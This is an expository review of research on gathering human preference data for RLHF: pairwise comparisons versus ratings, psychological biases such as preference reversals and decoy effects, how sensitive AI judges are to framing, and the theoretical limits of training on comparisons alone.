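Comparisons can involve more than two options at a time. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that sorts clips of a simulated robot into clusters of similar behaviour. The user picks two groups of clips and says which group is better, and the program turns that one judgement into several preferences between clips.

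Ten people with experience of reinforcement learning spent 21 minutes with this tool and 21 minutes with ordinary pairs, teaching a one-legged robot to move to the right. They gave 86.7% more preferences with groups than with pairs, and 10.8% of their group preferences contradicted the robot's true reward, compared with 12.8% for pairs. The robots trained with groups earned 60.9% more reward on average, but with ten people this difference was not statistically significant. The participants found ordinary pairs easier to use.

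Preferences that come from one judgement about two groups are not independent, so 86.7% more of them does not mean 86.7% more information. Kompatscher and colleagues also ran simulations that limited every method to the same number of preferences. Groups that the program selected then did worse than pairs. Groups that a simulated user selected did somewhat better, though the difference could have been due to chance, and the simulated user knew the true rewards when choosing what to compare. The study did not include ratings. It suggests that pairs are convenient for the annotator but may not make the best use of her time.

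### What schools have learned

Teachers have faced the same problem with essays for much longer. In comparative judgement, they look at two pieces of work at a time and say which is better. Software then fits a model such as Bradley–Terry to their choices and gives each piece a score. In 2012 the assessment researcher Alastair Pollitt reported that an adaptive version, in which the software pairs pieces with similar scores so far, was often considerably more reliable than ordinary marking.

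Such claims usually rest on a figure called scale separation reliability. It estimates how much of the spread in scores reflects real differences between the essays:

reliability = (variance of the scores − average squared error of the scores) / variance of the scores

If the scores have a variance of 4 and the average squared error is 0.8, the reliability is 0.8. The formula gives the right answer only if the model's estimate of its errors is right.

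Tom Bramley of the exam organisation Cambridge Assessment argued in 2015 that adaptive pairing inflates this figure. Suppose an average essay wins its first few comparisons by luck. The software then pairs it with other high-scoring essays. At that score it is expected to lose about half of those comparisons, so the losses do little to lower its score. It may never be compared with the ordinary essays that would have shown its score was too high. Lucky and unlucky starts therefore spread the scores out, and the formula counts much of the extra spread as real differences between essays. In Bramley's simulations, reliability was substantial even when the judges chose at random.

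Random pairing avoids this problem. Another check is to divide the judges into two groups, calculate scores from each group's choices, and see how closely the two sets match. Neither method shows that the judges are looking for the right things, because two groups of teachers who both favour long essays would produce closely matching scores.

Producing reliable scores from comparisons also takes many judgements. Verhavert and colleagues (2019), in a meta-analysis of 49 such assessments, found that each piece of work needed 10 to 14 comparisons for a reliability of 0.70, and 26 to 37 for 0.90. If each of 100 essays were compared 12 times, teachers would make 600 comparisons, since every comparison involves two essays. If each were compared 30 times, they would make 1,500. Reading both essays in full every time would then take 3,000 readings, whereas having two teachers mark every essay would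 take 200. The method can only compete with scoring on cost if each comparison is quick. Yang and colleagues cite a study in which its labour cost compared favourably with that of scoring.

AI developers avoid some of this work because a reward model can learn from comparisons even if each pair is judged only once. But a developer who wants to know exactly how good 100 particular answers are faces the same work as the teachers.

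### When to use each method

Comparisons are most likely to be more accurate than scores when many people each judge a few answers, because there is then no good way to estimate how generously each person scores. They also work well when the answers are similarly good, or when people are judging something they can perceive more easily than measure, like the pitch of a note. They suit RLHF, which doesn't need absolute scores.

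Scores are more useful when the same few people judge everything, because a developer can then correct for each person's scoring habits. They also make sense when the answers differ widely, or when people must read a lot of text before they can judge it, because one careful reading can then produce several pieces of information. A developer who needs to know whether an answer is good enough to use can't learn that from a choice between two answers.

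In many cases it is probably best to show people several answers together and ask them to score each one. They can then judge each answer against the others, and the scores still record how large the differences are. The results of HelpSteer2-Preference and both translation studies suggest this, although none of them tested the method against every alternative.

Shah and colleagues recommend first running a small trial, collecting judgements by each method on items where the truth is known and measuring the noise in both. This is harder when people are judging which answer they prefer. A developer can still check how often people give the same judgement when shown the same items again. The developer can also include some pairs in which the worse answer is longer, as Yang and colleagues did, to catch people who consistently favour length.

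## Does the way of asking change the preference?

Collecting more judgements averages out annotators' random mistakes, but it doesn't help when the question itself biases most people in the same direction. Psychologists found half a century ago that people can choose one option over another and yet put a higher price on the one they rejected. Researchers have since looked for similar effects in the data used to train AI.

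### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed 173 students pairs of imaginary bets like this one:

- **Safer bet:** a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- **Riskier bet:** a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

The two bets pay almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket to play each one, and named the lowest price they would sell it for.

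Participants chose the safer bet about half the time. In 83% of those cases, they then asked a higher price for the riskier bet. When they chose the riskier bet, they priced the safer one higher only 6% of the time. They reported equally strong preferences whether or not their prices later contradicted their choices, so they weren't indifferent between the bets.

Real money reduced the reversals but did not remove them. In another experiment, 14 students played the bets on a roulette wheel. The researchers reminded them of their earlier answers, let them change their minds, and bought any bet for which a random offer met the student's price, so students did best by naming an honest price. The students still priced the riskier bet higher in 56% of the cases where they had chosen the safer one. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same kind of reversal among casino patrons in Las Vegas (*Response-Induced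 Reversals of Preference in Gambling*).

Lichtenstein and Slovic also transcribed an interview with a student who had chosen the safer bet all three times he was asked. He priced it at 400 points each time, but priced the riskier bet at 500, 650 and 550. He said he was satisfied with his prices and his choices. If the riskier bet was worth 550 points to him, he should have been willing to buy it for 550, swap it for the safer bet he preferred, and sell that for 400, for a loss of 150 points.

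Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people who price a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust downwards, while people who choose between bets have no such starting point. In the experiment with 173 students, selling prices for the riskier bets averaged $3.56 above the bets' expected payout, while prices for the safer bets averaged 7 cents below it. The reversals therefore seem to come largely from inflated prices, which favours asking people to choose. In a further experiment with 49 pairs of bets, people set a higher price for a bet when the prize was bigger, but did not choose it more often. They chose a bet less often when the possible loss was bigger, though their price for it did not change.

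### Why choices and prices differ

Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988) offered a more general explanation in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*. They argued that people give more weight to the most important attribute when they choose than when they set a price or do a matching task. In a matching task, people fill in a missing value to make two options equally good, for example the price at which a slower laptop would be as good a deal as a faster one.

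Suppose an annotator judges two answers on accuracy and clarity. She gives answer A 9 for accuracy and 5 for clarity, and answer B 7 and 8. If accuracy gets 70% of the weight, A wins by 7.8 to 7.3. If it gets 50%, B wins by 7.5 to 7.0. The order changes when the weight on accuracy crosses 60%. So her preference could change even if her view of each answer's accuracy and clarity stayed the same, because the task had changed how much accuracy counted.

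Someone who is choosing can take the option that is better in the way that matters most, while someone who is matching has to work out how much of one quality makes up for a lack of another. Pricing bets may also distort people's judgements because the prizes are in dollars too, which makes them easy to turn into a price.

*Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* extends this result to other kinds of question. When people said how strongly they preferred one option, they favoured the most important attribute, as they did when choosing. They favoured it less when they rated the options, and least when they gave prices. This suggests that annotators who are asked how much better an answer is, as they were for Nvidia's HelpSteer2-Preference, still favour the most important attribute as they would in a plain choice.

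Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) also found that people ordered bets differently when they rated them than when they priced them, but the pattern did not fit the theory of changing weights. They proposed instead that the question changes how people combine the information about a bet. Varying which other bets people saw changed the numbers they gave but had little effect on the order.

Whichever theory is right, developers can't assume that ratings and choices measure the same preference. People give accuracy more weight when they choose than when they rate, which may be welcome if accuracy matters far more than anything else, but could be a problem if a developer wants annotators to balance several qualities.

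### How the other option can mislead

People often choose between several options but then live with only one. Side by side, they may notice a difference that they would never have noticed otherwise, and give it too much weight. Hsee and Zhang call this distinction bias. They asked students to imagine that they had written a book of poems and were selling it on campus, and to say how happy they would be with the sales, from 1 to 9:

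| Copies sold | Students who saw all four outcomes | Students who saw only one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.66 | 2.18 |
| 80 | 3.34 | 7.14 |
| 160 | 6.26 | 7.57 |
| 240 | 8.54 | 7.86 |

Students who saw all four outcomes expected to be much happier selling 240 copies than 80. Among students who saw only one outcome, selling 240 copies rather than 80 made almost no difference, though selling none did.

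Hsee and Zhang argue that someone who sees a single value can usually tell whether it is good or bad, but not how good or bad. A difference of degree therefore looks larger in a comparison than it feels afterwards, while the difference between good and bad is obvious in both cases. The bias also disappeared when the outcome was a professor's grade for the book instead of its sales, because students already know how good a B is.

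In another experiment, people chose between writing about a failure in their lives while eating a 15-gram chocolate and writing about a success while eating a 5-gram one. Some people chose for themselves, and others chose for strangers who would never learn of the alternative. In both groups, 65% picked the failure with the larger chocolate. But people who were assigned that task rated their experience at −0.71 on a scale from −4 to 4, compared with 2.41 for people assigned the success and the smaller chocolate. The people choosing for strangers were in much the same position as annotators, who compare two answers for users who will probably see only one.

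Anvari, Olsen and colleagues (2021), in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, repeated two of Hsee and Zhang's experiments. They reproduced the result about book sales, but FORRT, an organisation that promotes reproducible research, lists the replication as mixed overall.

How much distinction bias matters for AI depends on how the difference between two answers affects the user. If one answer is slightly more polished, a user who sees only the other will hardly miss the polish, and people comparing the two will overvalue it. But if one answer lists more of a drug's side effects, a user who sees only the shorter list may be just as happy and still be worse off. Hsee and Zhang measured how people felt, so their results are not a reason to distrust comparisons in cases like this.

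Adding a third option can also change which of two options people prefer. Suppose a shop sells two pairs of headphones. The first has a 30-hour battery and scores 6 out of 10 for sound, and the second has a 15-hour battery and scores 9. The shop then adds a third pair with a 12-hour battery and a sound score of 8. Nobody should buy the third pair, because the second is better in both respects. But the third pair makes the second look better, so more people may choose the second over the first. Psychologists call this the attraction effect and the third pair a decoy. Simonson and Tversky attribute the effect to contrast, meaning that people like an option more when its trade-offs look favourable next to the others on offer.

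The attraction effect requires at least three options, so a decoy can't distort a choice between two answers shown alone. A decoy could distort the rankings of four to nine answers that OpenAI collected for InstructGPT. The Bradley–Terry model can't represent the effect, because it assumes that the chance of preferring A to B depends only on those two answers.

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested whether a third answer affects how AI judges, which are language models that stand in for annotators, rank two others. They had two Llama 3 models rank three answers, then swapped the third answer for a different one. The judges reversed their order for the other two answers in 7% to 17% of cases, more often when the third answer came first. The researchers had not chosen the third answers to act as decoys, so the study shows that context affects AI judges but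 does not show that they are subject to the attraction effect.

### Ratings and choices of chatbot answers

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected ratings and comparisons of 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, an early chatbot. Thirteen people rated single answers from 1 to 7, and thirteen others compared answers in pairs, with the option of a tie. The researchers then checked whether the answer with the higher rating had also won the comparison:

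| Result | Share of human judgements |
|---|---|
| Ratings and comparisons agreed | 40.6% |
| Ratings tied, but the comparison had a winner | 27.5% |
| Ratings had a winner, but the comparison was a tie | 17.5% |
| Ratings and comparisons had opposite winners | 14.2% |

Bansal and colleagues report that people's scores and comparisons disagreed about 60% of the time, and they found a similar rate when GPT-3.5 gave both kinds of judgement. But in most of the human disagreements, one method produced a tie. When both methods produced a winner, it was the same answer about two-thirds of the time.

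Much of the disagreement may also come from differences between people. Even when everyone was comparing, a fourth person agreed with the combined verdict of three others only 62.7% of the time, counting a tie against a winner as half an agreement. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the same annotators rated and compared answers with both answers in view, and their ratings and comparisons agreed much more closely.

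It is hard to say which qualities each method rewarded. Bansal and colleagues write in their summary that people gave higher ratings to denser answers but favoured accuracy when comparing. But in the example they discuss, the people comparing preferred the denser answer and found the other one dull, while the raters marked the denser answer down for its density and for not following the instructions.

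The method also affected how much a trained system seemed to improve. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. They measured how often the chosen answer beat one from an older OpenAI model. When people judged by comparing, the reward model trained on comparisons raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points, and the one trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When people judged by rating, the gains were 4.3 and 5 points, respectively. A developer who uses comparisons for both training and testing may therefore see a larger improvement than ratings would show.

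Tripathi and colleagues found that AI judges are easier to distract when they compare answers than when they score them. They recorded which of two answers a judge preferred, then had another model rewrite the losing answer to sound more confident, elaborate or flattering without changing its facts. The judges switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases when comparing, but in about 9% when scoring each answer from 1 to 7.

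Coarse scores may explain part of the difference. In a separate test, the researchers gave judges pairs of answers that followed a set of formatting instructions equally well. The judges gave both answers the same score in 85% to 93% of pairs, but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of comparisons. A judge that gives nearly every answer the same score will rarely change its verdict. But coarseness isn't the whole explanation, because when one answer broke the instructions and sounded confident, judges could still identify the better answer by scoring, but were much less accurate when comparing.

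The judges were Llama and Qwen models from 2024, so newer ones may be harder to fool. The results do not show that people are equally easy to distract, though the lawyers in JudgmentBench tended to prefer longer answers when comparing. Distinction bias would predict this pattern, because a difference in tone is much more obvious when the answers are side by side.

### Are the responses preferences at all?

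So far, the evidence suggests that people form at least some preferences while they are answering, using whatever the question brings to mind. Psychologists call these constructed preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI developers should find out whether annotators' responses reflect preferences before deciding how to combine them. They distinguish four kinds of response:

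- **Non-attitude:** the annotator has no preference but answers anyway.
- **Constructed preference:** the annotator forms a preference on the spot, and might form a different one if the question made something else stand out.
- **Measurement artifact:** the response reflects a problem with the task, such as confusing instructions or an annotator who did not read the answer.
- **Genuine preference:** the response reflects what the annotator actually values, though her view may not be fully settled.

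They propose four tests of an annotator's consistency. A developer can ask her about the same item at different times, reword the question, or reverse the order of the answers. The developer can also check whether she takes a similar position on different items that involve the same value.

Ghafouri and colleagues applied some of these tests to existing ratings in the PRISM dataset. One person had rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers found 44 cases in which someone gave identical replies scores at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 of these as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. For example, one annotator scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. These labels are interpretations,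 and the researchers can't rule out that someone who rated a greeting inconsistently was bored.

In PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful requests are, the researchers identified three pairs of requests that asked for the same thing in different words. A person's ratings of the two versions differed by no more than 15 points 71% of the time, but by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

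Ghafouri and colleagues report that leaving out inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. They repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote, counting a rating above 50 as harmful. According to their appendix, 17 verdicts changed when they drew only from the more consistent half of annotators, and 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. PluriHarms has 150 requests, so 17 would be about 11%. Adding the two counts gives about 18.7%, which is close to the published figure.

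Their measure of inconsistency also has a problem. For each annotator, they divided the variance of her ratings within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, by the variance they would expect from a random selection of her ratings, rather than using repeated questions. But requests on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. An annotator could sensibly give 5 to a question about how airport scanners detect weapons and 95 to a request for bomb-making instructions, and this measure would count the gap as inconsistency.

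Annotators who were more consistent by this measure rated requests 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that inconsistency makes the combined ratings too permissive. It could equally mean that rating almost everything on a sensitive theme as harmful raises a person's consistency score. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has shown that filtering annotators this way produces a better reward model. Both datasets consist of ratings, so they don't show how often people would contradict themselves when choosing between two answers.

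### Changing how people express a preference

If the question affects the answer, a developer could try to choose one that produces more useful answers. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this with a simple game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2026). A vehicle loses a point for every move, gains one for each coin, and gains 50 for reaching its destination. The researchers taught people these rules, then asked them to compare short sections of the vehicle's route.

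Suppose both sections start from the same place and last three moves. In one, the vehicle collects two coins while driving away from its destination, for a total of −1. In the other, it drives straight towards its destination and collects nothing, for a total of −3. The first section has earned more points so far, but it leaves the vehicle six moves further from its destination, so driving straight was the better decision. Someone who knows the rules perfectly could reasonably prefer either section, depending on what she takes "better" to mean.

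Most RLHF methods assume that people compare paths by the points collected on each. The researchers tried three ways to get people to choose by either points or the quality of the decisions. They showed the relevant number beside each path, trained people to work it out, or changed the question. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" The alternatives asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" or reflected "better decision-making".

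| What the researchers changed | Did choices shift towards points collected? | Did choices shift towards better decisions? |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed the relevant number | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people to work out the number | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people in one game, then tested them in another | Yes | No |
| Changed the question | Slightly | No significant shift |

Showing people the number isn't practical outside an experiment, because it requires knowing the scoring rule that the reward model is supposed to learn. Training and rewording are practical, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested them on groups of only nine or ten people. Their statistical tests also treated the judgements as independent, although each person made many, so the results are less certain than they look. In a version of the game with an element of chance, neither new question significantly shifted people's choices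 in the intended direction, and one made the choices fit a standard the researchers weren't aiming for.

In most of the experiments, reward models learned from the altered choices led to near-perfect play more often. But results were comparatively poor when people learned to count points and then judged routes in the same game.

The researchers had taught everyone the same scoring rules, so the new questions and training changed how people applied those rules, not what the rules rewarded. This should reassure a developer who wants to improve the question without changing what people value. Developers can be less sure of this with a chatbot, because nobody knows the "true" score of an answer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also note that most chatbot training judges a single reply, where the two standards agree. The standards could differ in longer conversations, where a reply that asks a clarifying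 question gives the user nothing useful yet but might still be the best decision.

### When a constructed preference is still useful

We can still learn something about a person from a preference she forms on the spot. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that an annotator who picks answer A over answer B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and that training on that preference can be reasonable. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 75% chance of picking A corresponds to a gap of about 1.1 between the two answers' latent scores.

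This works when her choices vary because she weighs real considerations differently each time. For example, an answer can be both balanced and evasive, and she might respond to one quality one time and the other the next. It doesn't work when she has no preference or when her choice depends on which answer came first.

The developer also has to collect judgements in more than one context. Suppose 70% of people prefer A when asked which answer is more helpful, but only 40% prefer it when asked which one they would rather receive. Ten thousand responses to the first question would give a precise figure of 70%, and the reward model would learn that people clearly prefer A. Asking each question half the time would give 55%, which better reflects how weak the preference is. If the developer knows that only one question matches how people will use the chatbot, it makes more sense to ask that one.

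Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between so that the annotator is less likely to remember their first answer. In their example, five annotators each judge 2,000 items at 50 cents per item, which costs $5,000. Repeating 5% of the items adds $250 and gives each annotator 100 repeats, well above the 15 to 20 the researchers consider necessary.

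Repeating items won't reveal every problem. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will give consistent responses, even if the developer meant "reassuring". To discover the mismatch, the developer would probably have to ask her what she thinks the word means.

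## What does a choice between two answers leave out?

An annotator's choice records only which answer she prefers, even if she has a settled view, understands the question as the developer meant it, and would answer the same way next week. It doesn't record how much better she thinks that answer is, or whether she finds either one acceptable. When a developer pools choices from thousands of prompts, they don't show whether a gain on one prompt is worth a loss on another.

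### How much better is the winner?

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) describes two hypothetical pairs of answers. In the first, the answers are identical except that one has an obvious spelling mistake. In the second, one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong medical advice. Nearly everyone would pick the better answer in both cases. Because the Bradley–Terry model infers the gap between two answers from how often people pick each one, it would treat both improvements as about equally large. How reliably people pick the better answer is therefore a poor measure of how much the difference matters.

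Most preference datasets contain only one label per pair, so they don't even show how often people would pick each answer. If 55% of people would choose A in one pair and 95% in another, both pairs will probably enter the dataset as a win for A. The reward model has to estimate the strength of each preference from what it has learned about similar pairs, as Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues point out in *ResponseRank* (2025).

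More labels wouldn't fully solve this, because people differ. Suppose 80% of people prefer A by 1 point of latent score and 20% prefer B by 10 points. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the whole group will choose A about 58% of the time, although B is better by 1.2 points on average. They would choose A just as often if everyone preferred it by 0.34 points. Win rates alone therefore can't reliably identify the answer with the highest average value, according to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of work that applies voting theory to AI.

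A forced choice also hides indecision. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) observes that an annotator may find a choice clear, feel torn over something important, or think the difference too small to matter, and the dataset will look the same in each case. Allowing ties does not fully solve this. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) reports that a draw between two chatbots mostly reflects how easy or objective the question was, and is weak evidence that the chatbots are equally good.

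A choice alone doesn't show how strong the preference is, but people can be asked. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They preferred the same answer again in 73.9% of cases where they had first called it much better, and in 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. We would expect this difference if people's ratings of strength reflect how strong their preferences are, but with so few comparisons it could be due to chance.

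Developers then have to turn these grades into numbers. For Llama 2, Meta tried requiring hand-picked gaps of 3 points for "significantly better", 2 for "better" and 1 for "slightly better". Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, instead had the reward model learn where one grade ends and the next begins. With one starting model, this produced 35% fewer wrong orderings on RewardBench than training on plain choices did, but with another, the older method of weighting each pair by its grade did slightly better.

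*GOPO* (2026) takes the opposite approach. It observes that the gaps between the scores a reward model learns from comparisons are often biased, so it trains the language model only on the rank order of answers. This avoids relying on gaps that may be wrong, but it can't supply the missing information about how strongly people prefer one answer to another.

### Is either answer good enough?

If a chatbot writes 16 drafts and a reward model picks the best, the user may get the least bad of 16 poor answers. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, propose letting annotators reject every answer they see. Rejecting everything counts as zero, a reference point that ordinary comparisons lack. If people choose an answer 60% of the time and reject everything 20% of the time, its score is the natural logarithm of 60/20, or about 1.1. A score above zero means that people are more likely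 to choose the answer than to reject everything.

Rho and Lee used these scores to make a system return an answer only if it was likely to be acceptable. In a test on film reviews, this reduced the number of unacceptable answers returned by 70%. The annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference could also say that neither answer was valid, but Nvidia's researchers used that label only to remove pairs from the data.

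People's standards change, which affects judgements of whether an answer is acceptable but mostly doesn't affect comparisons. On the public website Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and can vote that both are bad. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that had not changed. On average, 17.1% of votes were "both are bad", and for the same pair that share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It also rose among votes from the same internet address, which suggests that individual visitors became harsher. Among the 2024 votes that named a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend.

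Prompts may also have become harder in ways the researchers couldn't measure, since their data did not include the prompts' text. The rise remained after they controlled for the website's difficulty labels. Their remedy is to keep collecting votes on models that don't change and use those votes to correct for the drift. When they estimated the drift from other models' votes, the average monthly rise fell from 1.40 points to 0.19.

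Researchers disagree about whether training suffers when both answers in a pair are bad. *AIR* (2025) compared sets of pairs with similar gaps in quality between the answers, and found that training on pairs with better answers produced much better models. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) found only a small effect, and one of its two models did slightly better after training on bad answers. But the answers in its pairs had identical scores, so there may have been little to learn from either the good pairs or the bad ones.

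### Trading one prompt against another

Training often makes some answers better and others worse. Whitfill and Slocum give an example with two models and three prompts. Model A fixes a dangerous medical error on the first prompt, an improvement worth 100. Model B has better style on the other two, improvements worth 0.2 each. A developer who counts wins will pick Model B, which wins on two of the three prompts, even though the improvements add up to 100 for A and 0.4 for B.

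Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only judgments of which answer is better can always find the best available model, however many comparisons it has. Their proof imagines two developers, such as a hospital and a greeting-card company, who agree about which answer is better on every prompt. But the hospital cares more about a medical prompt, and the card company cares more about a request for a poem. Their comparisons are identical, so any such method will give both the same model. If there are two available models, one better on the medical prompt and the other on the poem, one developer will get the wrong model.

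The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The developer has a single, consistent ranking of all possible models, so the problem doesn't come from disagreement between people.
- How much the developer values an answer to one prompt doesn't depend on how the model answers the others, so the value of a model is a sum over prompts.
- The labels show only the direction of each preference, without random variation that might reveal its strength.
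- The developer can't always have the best answer to every prompt in one model.

The last assumption matters most in practice, because a model that could improve everywhere at once would face no trade-offs. Whitfill and Slocum tested this by following 100 held-out pairs while training a model with direct preference optimization. The model fitted the annotators' preference worse after training than before on 27 of them. So some trade-offs do occur, although a worse fit to a preference doesn't always mean a worse answer.

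The developer needs to know how much better one answer is than the other, in a unit that means the same on every prompt. Labels such as "much better" don't guarantee this, because an annotator may use the same label to compare two limericks and to compare a correct drug dose with a fatal one. The theorem doesn't mean that developers need absolute scores, and it doesn't show that comparisons usually pick the wrong model.

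### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum suggest using money to measure how strongly annotators prefer one answer to another. Annotators see two answers, say which is better, and state the most they would pay to get it instead of the other. They still judge each answer against the other, as they do when they only choose between them.

Five hired annotators gave about 25,000 such judgements on pairs from Chatbot Arena and a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Some judgements used a reference improvement worth 1 as the unit instead of money. The annotators reported that stating a value took roughly 6 to 10% longer than choosing, though nobody seems to have timed them. In one example with a high value, 6.34, the worse answer to a question about data structures was only a spreadsheet error message. In another with a low value, 0.13, both answers explained "nuclear family"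 correctly, but one was more formal.

The researchers then adapted direct preference optimization to train a model to match the stated value of each improvement. On held-out pairs, its squared error in predicting these values was 55.92% lower than that of a model trained on choices alone. This shows that the values follow a pattern a model can learn, but not that they measure what matters, since a model trained to predict stated values should be better at predicting them.

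A more direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that annotators could also say which model they preferred overall. Training on stated values favoured the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, and training on choices did so in 83.3%. In the 48 cases where the two methods picked different models, the figures were 91.7% for stated values and 33.3% for choices.

For a realistic test, the researchers trained a small chatbot on each kind of data:

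| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on stated values |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked the preferred answer higher | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighting pairs by stated value | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighting pairs by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| The same, only pairs that differed in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| The same, only pairs that differed in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
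| Win rate against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The model trained on stated values did better on substance and worse on style, which fits the theory. But both models ranked the preferred answer higher only about half the time, no better than guessing. With a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model, both did so only 34% of the time. The experiment suggests that stated values can redirect training towards what matters, but it is weak evidence about how much they would improve a well-trained chatbot.

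### Are stated payments a sound scale?

The annotators never paid anything, and people tend to overstate what they would pay when the question is hypothetical. In a meta-analysis of such studies, the average overstatement was 21%. *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods*, a review of 50 papers, found that hypothetical values were on average 3.2 times the real ones.

If everyone overstated every value by the same proportion, it would do no harm, because training depends only on how the values compare. But *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) found that people overstate by a larger proportion for expensive products. If the same is true of chatbot answers, an improvement worth $1 might be valued at $1.10 and one worth $100 at $150. The model would then give up too many small improvements for each large one.

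Whitfill and Slocum divide each annotator's values by how widely those values vary, because some annotators spend more freely than others. This makes a generous annotator comparable with a frugal one, but it can also remove real differences. An annotator who saw mostly medical questions would have good reason to give larger and more varied values than one who saw mostly poems, and the correction would shrink her values.

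People may also favour different qualities when they set a price than when they choose, as the experiments with bets showed. An annotator can't put a fair price on an error she hasn't noticed. Each training item had only one annotator, and in a separate check two annotators agreed only about 67% of the time. A developer who already knows that medical errors matter more than style could give medical prompts more weight without asking anyone for a price. That would account for differences between topics, but not for the difference between a trivial and a fatal error within the same topic.

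### Would unlimited comparisons be enough?

In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) consider the best possible case for comparisons, in which the developer has unlimited computing power and can get any comparison at any time, without errors. Post-training is the training a language model receives after it has learned from large amounts of text.

They treat a language model as a fixed set of ways of answering, which post-training assigns to prompts. The model can't tell every prompt apart, so many prompts have to share a way of answering. The three prompts below illustrate the problem, with numbers that follow the pattern of an example in the paper:

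| Way of answering | Value on prompt 1 | Value on prompt 2 | Value on prompt 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.6 |

If the model has to answer all three prompts in the same way, C is best, but it doesn't come first on any of them. C wins three of its six comparisons with the others, while A wins four of its six. Standard RLHF favours whatever wins the most comparisons, so it picks A. Zhao and colleagues compare this to an election in which each prompt is a voter and C is a compromise candidate everybody likes fairly well.

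Whitfill and Slocum's theorem shows that a developer can pick the wrong model, but not how bad the mistake can be. Zhao and colleagues prove that, for any starting model and any method that uses only comparisons, there is some goal on which the trained model falls short of the best available one by a factor that grows at least with the square root of the number of ways of answering. With 100 times as many ways of answering, the minimum shortfall in the worst case is about ten times as large. The proof assumes the developer already has all the comparisons, so collecting more wouldn't help.

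A developer could use random variation in people's choices to infer how strongly they prefer one answer to the other, but only if the developer knew exactly how that variation depends on the strength of preference. Zhao and colleagues show that the problem can remain even when choices follow one version of the Bradley–Terry model.

They suggest that comparisons may discourage careful reasoning for the same reason. A model that goes back to check its work will catch some mistakes, but on an easy problem the checking only makes the answer longer. For each of 50 questions, they paired a correct answer that backtracked with one that didn't. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for an annotator, preferred the direct answer in a large majority of cases. That preference is reasonable for each pair on its own, but a model trained on it could lose the habit of checking its work, which it needs for harder problems.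 They did not test whether people have the same preference.

These are worst cases, and comparisons have clearly helped to produce useful chatbots. As a remedy, Zhao and colleagues cite a result from voting theory that adding a few scores to a full set of rankings keeps the worst-case loss below a fixed limit. A developer might therefore collect mostly choices, but on a small share of items also ask people how much better one answer is, or whether either answer is very bad.

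### Response time as a clue

People usually decide faster when they have a strong preference, so a developer could also use decision time to estimate how strong a preference is, without asking. Psychologists often describe this with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence about two options until it favours one of them by a set amount. The evidence reaches that amount sooner when the options differ greatly in value than when they are nearly equal.

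Response time is most useful where choices give the least information. If the gap between two latent scores grows from 4 to 6, the share of people choosing the better answer rises only from 98.2% to 99.8%, but under the drift-diffusion model the average decision time falls by about 31%. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) used this relationship to learn rewards more accurately than from choices alone, including in a test on images.

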